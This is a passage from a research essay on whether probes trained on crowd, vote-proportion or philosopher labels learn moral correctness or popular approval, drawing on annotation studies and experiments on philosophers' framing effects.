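The main argument for filtering is that people's moral judgments are most likely to be correct when a case is clear. Nearly everyone condemns kicking a dog for barking, and they are unlikely to all be mistaken. A probe that learned wrongness from cases like this might also detect it where people are divided, or where most of them are mistaken.

Filtering by agreement works only if correct verdicts attract more agreement than shared errors do. Otherwise the filter makes shared errors more common in the data, as it did in the first calculation. Nobody has measured whether correct moral judgments attract more agreement, and doing so would require knowing which popular judgments are mistaken.

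For a probe to learn correctness, the model must also represent correctness prominently enough for training to find it. When people judge clear cases correctly, their labels match both what is right and what they approve of, so a probe could learn approval instead.

Finally, a probe trained on clear cases will work on hard ones only if whatever separates right from wrong in the clear cases also does so in the hard ones. Many hard cases are hard because considerations conflict, and cases where every consideration supports the same verdict contain no information about how to weigh them against each other. A probe trained on the dog and the wallet might still judge the comforting lie correctly, but only if the model already combines honesty and kindness into a sound overall verdict. The easy-to-hard experiments with known answers found only partial transfer, even without this problem.

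Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, tested filtering directly, though on offensive language rather than morality. Five crowd workers judged each of 10,753 tweets. The workers were unanimous on 43%, split four to one on 29%, and split three to two on 28%. The researchers then trained the same kind of language model separately on 900 tweets from each group.

| Training tweets | Number | F1 score |
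|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| Four to one | 900 | 0.734 |
| Three to two | 900 | 0.639 |
| Unanimous and four to one | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| All three groups | 2,700 | 0.745 |

These results support a four-of-five agreement threshold, which gave the best score. Adding the most disputed tweets made the model slightly worse, despite the larger training set. Yet the disputed labels were not random, since a model trained only on them did better than guessing. The disputed tweets included rhetorical questions and a call to set fire to Fox News "(metaphorically)", which people can reasonably read in different ways.

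High-agreement training data worked best even for disputed test tweets, but scores on those tweets were only about 0.55 to 0.57. Unreliable labels may explain these low scores as much as any failure by the model to extend from clear cases to hard ones. Suppose 60% of the public would call a tweet offensive, and five annotators split three to two over it. The majority will call it offensive only 60% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of public opinion would be marked wrong on about 40% of such tweets.

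ETHICS leaves contested moral cases unlabelled. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit scenarios on which votes were within ten points of 50–50, and tested whether models trained on clear cases were less certain about them. The chance that a model was less certain about a contested scenario than about a clear one was 56% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The models date from 2018 and 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can learn to predict clear verdicts without learning to reliably recognise cases that divide people.

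Later work found ways to detect controversy from a model's output. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lists values, rights and duties relevant to an action and estimates how relevant each is and whether it supports the action. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. The system multiplies each consideration's relevance by its support and adds up the results to reach a verdict. Its verdict was less certain for actions in Social Chemistry 101 that annotators expected people to disagree about, although nobody had trained it to predict disagreement.

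More recent models still differ most from people on contested cases. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and rewrote them to make models less likely to recognise them. They asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the proportions that found the conduct acceptable. The proportions were close where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, they differed by about 34 percentage points for the GPT models and 30 for a combination of models from several companies.

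Arithmetic explains some of this pattern. A model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by 5 percentage points where 95% of people agreed and by 45 where 55% did. The models did better than that on divided cases, but they often kept giving the same answer. Their explanations also used fewer values, with the ten most common making up 81.6% of the total, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

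Russo and colleagues then told the models which values to weigh, drawing on the values people mention when discussing similar topics. This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, so the models could produce a wider range of verdicts than they did by default. A probe trained only on near-unanimous labels would probably have a similar bias towards confident verdicts, since its training data would include no cases that should get a middling score.

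### Training on all the votes

Instead of discarding disputed examples, researchers can train a probe on the proportion of annotators who chose each verdict. If s is the proportion who called an action wrong and p is the probe's probability of "wrong", the penalty becomes

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

The cross-entropy penalty is lowest when p, the probe's probability that an act is wrong, equals s, the share of annotators who call it wrong. If 60% of annotators call a lie wrong, a probe that gives 0.60 has a penalty of 0.67, and one that gives 0.99 has a penalty of 1.85. With a majority label of "wrong", s would be 1, and the more confident probe would have the lower penalty.

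Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, tried keeping only high-agreement examples of moral judgments from Reddit and from crowd workers. Their Reddit collection has about 626,000 verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes. In one anecdote, someone closes the door on a salesperson before he can speak, and all seven voters blame the salesperson. The researchers also estimated the best score any predictor could achieve, given how much people disagree.

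Training on vote proportions slightly improved predictions of the votes. For the better of two language models, it closed about 5% of the gap to the best possible score on the anecdotes and about 10% on the simpler task of choosing the less ethical of two actions. Difficulty understanding the long anecdotes probably limited the predictions more than the choice of labels did.

The results may be more favourable for probes. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on fixed activations from larger models, much as one trains a probe, though these classifiers were not linear. On a politeness dataset, training on vote proportions left accuracy at 52% but brought the predicted proportions closer to the annotators' votes. Averaged over three datasets, none about moral verdicts, the distance between predictions and votes fell by 32% on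 a standard measure.

Training on the individual votes has a similar effect to training on the proportion of votes. Five copies of a scenario, three labelled "wrong" and two "not wrong", give exactly five times the loss of one copy labelled 0.6 "wrong". Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found in *Same Target, Different Basins* that individual votes worked better for image classifiers when each image had only a few votes, even though the two methods have the same objective on average. This difference should mostly disappear for a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, because such a probe has only one best solution.

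Most of Social Chemistry 101 can't be filtered by actual agreement, since most of its rules have only one annotator. The dataset does record how many people each annotator thought would agree with a rule, but these estimates are a poor substitute for real votes. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examined the estimates for the 400 rules with 50 annotators each and found that annotators agreed with one another no better than chance (−0.032, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Keeping only rules with high anticipated agreement may therefore mostly select annotators who tend to expect others to agree.

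A score of 0.5 from a probe trained on vote proportions is ambiguous. It could mean that half of people would condemn an action, or that everyone agrees about it but the probe can't determine which verdict they share. Lourie and colleagues separated these cases by having the model output a positive number for each verdict. Outputs of (50, 50) indicate a confident prediction of an even split. Outputs of (0.5, 0.5) also imply an average proportion of one half, but they indicate that the true proportion is probably near 0 or 1. An ethics probe could use two outputs in the same way, which would make it more useful for deciding which cases to send to a human reviewer.

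Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, a model should learn the distribution of their votes. That is right if the aim is to predict what people think. Lourie and colleagues state that even an ideal predictor of these votes would capture only how people judge a case on average. A probe trained on vote proportions therefore still measures approval, though in more detail than one trained on majority labels.

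The score doesn't measure how serious a wrong is. If 99% of people condemn both pushing in front of someone in a queue and pushing someone under a train, both acts should get a score of 0.99.

The scores can even mislead when most annotators share an error. In the calculation above, 20% of annotators mistakenly call an ordinary good deed wrong, and only 10% call the clerk's dismissal wrong. A probe that predicted these proportions perfectly would score the good deed 0.20 and the dismissal 0.10, so the dismissal would look like the better act. The 10% who objected to the dismissal were right, but the vote count doesn't distinguish them from people who pressed the wrong button.

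Recording who cast each vote could help with this. Ren and colleagues could predict individual annotators' labels better because those annotators differed consistently. Similarly, a probe with separate weights for each annotator might learn that one worker in 1935 objected whenever an employer dismissed a woman for marrying, and predict that she would object in new cases too. An agreement filter would have discarded her opinion, and a vote proportion would have mixed it with other people's mistakes. But researchers would still need a reason to trust her judgment over the other annotators'.

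## Do labels from experts or moral philosophers change what is learned?

An agreement filter can't remove an error that nearly every annotator makes, but a different group of annotators, such as trained safety staff or moral philosophers, might not make it. Replacing the crowd with one of these groups would change what a probe learns only if the new labels differ from the crowd's often enough, and would improve it only if the new annotators are right where the labels differ.

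### Trained annotators

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared crowd and expert labels on 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The crowd was 104 workers in the United States, recruited in roughly equal numbers from different age groups and races, and every worker judged every conversation. Each conversation also had a label from trust-and-safety experts, who typically write the guidelines for such ratings.

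| | Experts said safe | Experts said unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority said safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority said unsafe | 4% | 20% |

Replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' would change 34% of them, mostly from safe to unsafe. The crowd's majority vote accepted 60% of the conversations that the experts rejected.

The experts objected to bias much more often than the crowd did. They cited bias about inherited attributes such as race 24.6% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the crowd, and bias about gender or sexuality 11.5% of the time, compared with 2.8%. The crowd more often cited harmful advice. In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask, then asked why the user wanted to know. The experts called this unsafe, but 70 of the 104 crowd workers called it safe.

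In another conversation, the chatbot wished a user fun with some fireworks. The experts called that unsafe too, because fireworks are regulated goods. That judgment depends on company policy, which crowd workers can't be expected to know in detail. The two groups' ratings correlated at only 0.39 on policy breaches, compared with 0.70 on political affiliation. A probe trained on the expert labels would therefore learn more about the policy, but not necessarily more about harm.

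Some crowd workers also noticed some of what the experts noticed. When a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responded cheerfully, 71% of Black workers called the conversation unsafe, as the experts did, but only 44% of white workers did. Wang and colleagues prefer to treat such differences as different kinds of expertise rather than as crowd errors. They could not examine what qualified the experts as experts because the dataset does not include the experts' backgrounds.

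Training makes annotators more consistent. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people judged whether each of 150 passages moralised. The project's leader and two doctoral researchers agreed with one another more than the two student assistants did. But these three had worked with the project's definitions for over a year, so they may just have shared a definition. The students' labels were closer than the experienced annotators' to those of language models. If that is generally true of less experienced annotators, a probe may fit crowd labels better than expert labels only because the model's labels already resemble those of novices.

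One dataset, MP-ETHICS, comes closer to expert moral verdicts. *EALM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, using 25 annotators who had taken ethics courses. They judged scenarios written by ChatGPT, marking each one acceptable or unacceptable under each of the five headings in ETHICS, such as justice and utilitarianism. The scenarios are new rather than taken from ETHICS and have no earlier crowd labels, so we can't count how many labels the annotators' ethics courses changed. The researchers also kept only scenarios with at least 90% agreement and released just 200 of them, which is very few for training a probe with thousands of weights.

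### Are moral philosophers better judges?

In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers can be experts on what people ought to do. The article challenged the view, which Singer (2024) illustrates with a remark by C. D. Broad, that it is "no part of the professional business of moral philosophers" to tell people how to act. Singer reasoned that reaching a sound moral conclusion takes information, time and skill in argument. Moral philosophers are practised in argument, know the concepts, and can work on moral questions full-time, so they should reach sound conclusions more often than people without those advantages.

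This supports the conclusions philosophers reach after long study more than the labels they give in a few seconds, because a one-sentence scenario leaves them little to investigate. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which compares the moral competence of language models with that of people, acknowledges a similar weakness in its own first experiment. Whoever writes a ready-made scenario has already picked out the morally relevant features, and noticing those features is a large part of moral competence.

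The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that there is no independent way to check whether a moral expert is reliable. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained, but people can only compare a moral expert's verdicts with other moral judgments, including their own. Philosophers' labels matter most for a probe where they contradict the crowd's, and McGrath's argument implies that nobody can independently confirm that the philosophers' labels are better in those cases.

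*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, though philosophers have an obvious interest in that answer.

Psychologists can test one part of expertise without knowing the right answers, by checking whether something irrelevant, such as the order of two questions, changes people's verdicts. If it does, some of those verdicts must be mistaken. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, ran this test on professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the scenarios changed all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

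The order of the earlier scenarios also affected which principles the philosophers later endorsed. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. After seeing the scenarios in one order, 62% of the philosophers endorsed it, compared with 46% after the other order.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger study that had a better chance of detecting any effect of expertise. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one scenario someone diverts it to a track where it kills one person, and in another someone pushes a hiker in front of it. Participants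 rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

The average rating for diverting the boxcar was 3.2 when that scenario came first and 4.2 when it came after a case like the hiker's. This is a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations, and it was no smaller for philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally bad in one order and 56% in the other. Among the other philosophers, 42% and 52% did, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

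The study also varied the wording of a choice between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One response would certainly save 200 of them. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Half of the participants read the same options described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. A scenario about a nuclear meltdown varied the wording in the same way.

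| Group | Chose the gamble when the options described deaths | Chose the gamble when they described lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other graduates | 83% | 43% |

Making participants wait and asking them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce these effects, and neither did familiarity with the problem, a stable opinion about it or self-reported expertise. The framing effect was weaker in the second scenario each person read. This counts against the suggestion that participants may have taken "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive in both scenarios. One of the 2012 results, that the order of the scenarios affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, didn't replicate.

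Later work has found some advantages for philosophers, but not large ones. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested the "expertise defence", the claim that philosophers' intuitions escape the biases found in laypeople. They tried five kinds of framing. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, and participants read either that this would save the five or that it would kill the fisherman.

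Across the five scenarios, framing influenced both philosophers and laypeople, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. By the researchers' stricter test, the wording of the shark scenario affected only laypeople, while the wording of a disease-type scenario also affected philosophers. In reply to a question from Schwitzgebel, Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage in particular cases, but that only experiments can show which ones.

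Horvath and Wiegmann also found no effect, in philosophers or undergraduates, of whether people imagine themselves or someone else acting when they judge a case. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported this effect in both groups, but Horvath and Wiegmann think it probably doesn't exist.

Order effects are a smaller problem for a dataset than wording effects. If each annotator sees the items in a different random order, order effects become random errors that mostly cancel out. Wording effects don't cancel out in this way, because every annotator reads the same wording. Suppose five philosophers label the disease scenario at the rates in the table. When the options describe deaths, at least four of them choose the gamble 72% of the time, so an ETHICS-style filter usually keeps the item as a clear case for gambling. When the options describe lives saved, at least four choose the certain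 option 49% of the time. The same choice can therefore enter the dataset twice with opposite labels. Researchers could catch this by having annotators judge several wordings of each item and dropping items whose label changes. This check would be as worthwhile for philosophers as for a crowd.

None of these experiments tests whether philosophers are right about something like the clerk's dismissal. Someone can be swayed by the order of boxcar scenarios and still recognize a prejudice that most people share. Philosophers' historical record on such prejudices is mixed. Jeremy Bentham argued against punishing homosexuality in the 1780s, but Aristotle defended slavery. In 1869 John Stuart Mill argued for the legal equality of husbands and wives, but also thought that a woman who marries generally chooses to put running a household first. A panel of philosophers in 1935 would probably have included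 a larger share of objectors to the dismissal than a crowd, but perhaps not a majority.

### Where philosophers and the public disagree

Philosophers' verdicts give a probe clearly different training labels only where philosophers largely agree with one another and disagree with the public. If philosophers are divided, the label depends on who is on the panel.

Philosophers are divided on eating meat. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* record the views of 1,785 philosophers in 2020. About 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating meat and other animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 26% thought that eating other animal products was permissible but eating meat was not. A crowd would almost certainly label eating a ham sandwich "not wrong", whereas philosophers would split almost evenly.

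In *do ethicists eat less meat* (2009), Eric Schwitzgebel describes a survey he conducted with Joshua Rust that asked ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments to rate the morality of regularly eating mammal meat. In the results, published in 2014, 60% of ethicists rated it morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. The majority label for eating meat therefore depends on which professors researchers ask. But a four-of-five rule would usually not label an act "wrong" if only 60% of ethicists condemn it.

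The death penalty is a better example of the kind of item needed. In the 2020 survey, about three-quarters of the philosophers who answered the question considered it impermissible, while a small majority of Americans at the time supported it for murder. But most people in much of western Europe also oppose it, so a probe that gave the philosophers' answer might have learned what the public elsewhere, or university staff in general, conventionally approve of.

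### What a second set of labels can add

The argument that training on crowd labels produces a probe for approval also applies to philosophers' labels, because philosophers share errors too. If philosophers are wrong about 2% of items instead of 5%, the approval probe's advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear.

Philosophers' labels could still be useful if their errors differ from the crowd's. A probe that flags kicking a dog could be detecting either harm or unconventionality, because the act involves both. Only one feature is present in cases such as farming pigs in cramped sheds, which is harmful but conventional, or wearing pyjamas to the office, which is unconventional but harmless. If philosophers label such cases by harm and the crowd labels them by convention, training a probe on each set of labels would show whether the two features can be distinguished in the model's activations.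 This wouldn't establish that harm is what makes acts wrong, but it would prevent researchers from mistaking one feature for the other.

Simply pooling the labels is less promising. Suppose several groups label the same 1,000 items, and each group gets 50 wrong, with no random errors. A probe for correctness would differ from each group's labels on 50 items. A probe for one group's approval would match all of that group's labels, and would differ from another group's labels wherever exactly one of the two groups is wrong. The approval probe's total number of mismatches therefore depends on how many errors that group shares with each of the others.

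| Groups pooled | Correctness probe | Approval probe, no shared errors | Approval probe, 10 of 50 shared | Approval probe, 40 of 50 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 150 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 5 | 250 | 400 | 320 | 80 |

When labels come only from a crowd and a panel of philosophers, correctness never fits them better than either group's approval does. With three groups, correctness fits better if each pair of groups shares fewer than a quarter of its errors. However many groups researchers add, each pair must share fewer than half of its errors.

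Philosophers probably share some of the crowd's errors, because they grow up in the same societies and often test moral theories against ordinary intuitions. Annotators from distant cultures might share fewer of those errors than local philosophers do, though they would also make errors of their own.

Keeping only the items on which the crowd and the philosophers agree may work better. If each group mislabels 50 of 1,000 items and they share 10 of those errors, this drops 80 items and leaves 10 wrong labels among 920, or 1.1%. If they share 40, it leaves 40 among 980, or 4.1%. Unlike filtering by agreement within one group, this removes every error that only one group makes, even if everyone in that group makes it. But nobody can count the shared errors without knowing which verdicts are correct.

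### Reasons instead of verdicts

Philosophers might contribute more by identifying what matters in a case than by judging it. For *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy, 64% of them with doctorates, wrote marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each of the 23,018 criteria describes something that good reasoning about the case should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 to 3. About 39% concern identifying the relevant considerations and 24% weighing them logically. Most of the rest concern clarity and practical help, and about 8% penalise harmful or illegal advice.

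The criteria are meant to be neutral between the sides of a dilemma. To check this, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets had similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. A probe trained on these scores could therefore learn to recognise careful reasoning, but not which conclusion is right. A defence of the clerk's dismissal could score well if it considered her income, her employer's reasons and the unfairness of applying the rule only to women.

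The individual criteria could provide more useful labels. To check an automated marker, two experts judged whether three models' answers to 100 dilemmas met each dilemma's criteria, for a total of 7,176 answer-criterion pairs. Their agreement was high, at 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels like these could train separate probes to detect, for example, whether an answer considers a patient's pain and whether it considers consent.

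Language models already seem able to identify most of the considerations that experts list. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write marking criteria for moral dilemmas and measured how much of the experts' criteria these covered. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6% and the much smaller Mistral 7B 85.7%. The same models met far fewer of the experts' criteria when they answered the dilemmas.

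A small, old model did about as well as much larger ones, so the test may be easy or its automated judge may give scores that are too high. Still, the result makes it plausible that a probe could find these considerations in a model's activations. Experts' labels, too, need checking for ordinary mistakes. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

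People who disagree about a verdict can often agree about the reasons relevant to it. An annotator in 1935 might have accepted the clerk's dismissal while agreeing that she lost her income, that her work had not suffered, and that a man would have kept his job. Probes trained on the annotator's labels for those three facts could get all of them right, even if a probe trained on the annotator's verdicts got the dismissal wrong.

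Models can also identify the kind of reason involved. Liga and colleagues gave 14 models five worked examples, then asked what a phrase was "a matter of". All 14 gave the highest probability to the standard that annotators had chosen, such as morality or prudence, in 81% to 92% of cases.

To get a verdict from such probes, someone has to decide how much each reason counts. If lost income counts three times as much as an employer's convenience, the dismissal may be wrong, and with the weights reversed it may not be. Choosing the weights is therefore a moral judgment, but people can inspect and argue about a handful of weights more easily than thousands of verdicts.

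Adding up reasons may also miss how they interact. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas between two moral concerns, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain. Most of each dilemma probe's direction lay outside the plane formed by the directions for the two concerns, so the model may represent the conflict as more than a combination of them. However, the probes were trained to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, with only 20 dilemmas for each pair of concerns, so some of the part outside the plane could come from topic, wording or noise.

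Instead of giving an overall verdict, experts can also label what a particular moral theory implies about each case. A philosopher can say what utilitarianism implies without being a utilitarian, so experts who disagree about which theory is true may still agree on these labels. The labels then record whether something conforms to a stated norm. Crowd workers wrote and judged the items in ETHICS, so the probes that Xu and colleagues trained on its five parts did not learn how philosophers apply such theories.

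*MoReBench* includes a better source of labels, a set of 150 dilemmas divided equally among five moral theories. Experts wrote the criteria for each dilemma, reasoning only within the assigned theory. Models met about 65% of the criteria for Kant's ethics and for Bentham's utilitarianism, and 57% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements among self-interested people.

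Even annotators who have studied ethics can apply a theory crudely. MP-ETHICS labels faking a painting and selling it to pay for a sick mother's treatment as acceptable under utilitarianism. Utilitarians would also count the buyer's loss and the damage fraud does to trust, and many would reject the sale. A probe trained on labels like this might learn that "utilitarian" means breaking a rule for a sympathetic reason.

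There is little evidence yet that combining ethical theories gives better verdicts. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) built a system from models based on separate theories and asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare it with Delphi on 20 pairs of sentences. They could judge only 16 of the pairs and found little difference between the systems, but such a small test could easily have missed a larger difference.

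### Training the same probe on both kinds of label

Nobody appears to have trained the same probe on crowd labels and on philosophers' labels and compared the results. The experiment would be feasible. If ten philosophers judged each of 2,000 short scenarios, they would give 20,000 verdicts, fewer than the criteria that experts wrote for *MoReBench*.

Both groups should judge the same scenarios and answer the same question, such as "Do you think this was wrong?" They should also say what they expect most people to think. A third group, of professors from other departments, would help separate the effects of philosophical training from those of education and political outlook.

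The two sets of labels also need to be equally noisy, because a noisier set would produce a different probe even if the two groups had the same opinions. Researchers could split each group in half and count how often the halves give different majority labels. Suppose this happens on 12% of scenarios for the crowd and 6% for the philosophers. Randomly flipping about 3.5% of the majority labels in each half of the philosophers would raise their rate to 12%.

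The angle between the two probe directions depends mostly on the choice of scenarios. Suppose a model has two equally large features, one for what the crowd approves of and one for what philosophers approve of. Suppose also that good and bad verdicts are equally common, and that the groups disagree equally often in each direction. The difference-in-means directions would then be separated by the following angles.

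| Share of scenarios on which the groups disagree | Direction from crowd labels | Direction from philosophers' labels | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | (2, 1.8) | (1.8, 2) | 6° |
| 20% | (2, 1.2) | (1.2, 2) | 28° |
| 50% | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 90° |

With ordinary scenarios, the two probes would look nearly identical even though the model represents the two kinds of approval separately. About half of the scenarios should therefore be ones on which the crowd and the philosophers disagreed in a pilot study. These should include both acts that only the crowd condemns and acts that only the philosophers condemn. Otherwise, a probe could fit the philosophers' labels just by being stricter.

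Noise alone also creates an angle between probes. Reblitz-Richardson fitted 2,049 parameters to only 64 examples. To check the resulting directions, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 random resamples of its data and counted a direction as stable if the average cosine with the original was above 0.8. For comparing the crowd with philosophers, the natural baseline is the angle between two probes, each trained on labels from one half of the crowd. If that angle is 25°, an angle of 28° between the crowd's probe and the philosophers' probe is very weak evidence that the philosophers' labels changed what was learned.

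Accuracy on new scenarios where the groups disagree would be more informative than the angle. The two groups' labels are opposite in these scenarios, so a probe that matches the crowd on 70% of them matches the philosophers on 30%. With 400 such scenarios, a probe guessing at random would seldom score below 45% or above 55%. The scenarios should come from topics left out of training. Otherwise, a probe could match the philosophers on meat just by learning to object whenever a text mentions it.

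If a probe trained on crowd labels and one trained on philosophers' labels each matched their own group's judgments on unfamiliar topics, that would show that the choice of annotators changes what a probe learns. If both matched the crowd, the philosophers' labels might have been too few or too noisy, or the model might represent popular approval much more prominently than the philosophers' judgments.

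The most surprising result would be a crowd-trained probe that matched the philosophers' judgments where they differed from the crowd's. That would mean the probe had learned something other than the crowd's approval. But if it matched the judgments of the professors from other departments just as often, it might only have learned what educated people tend to think, since educated people wrote much of the text the model was trained on.
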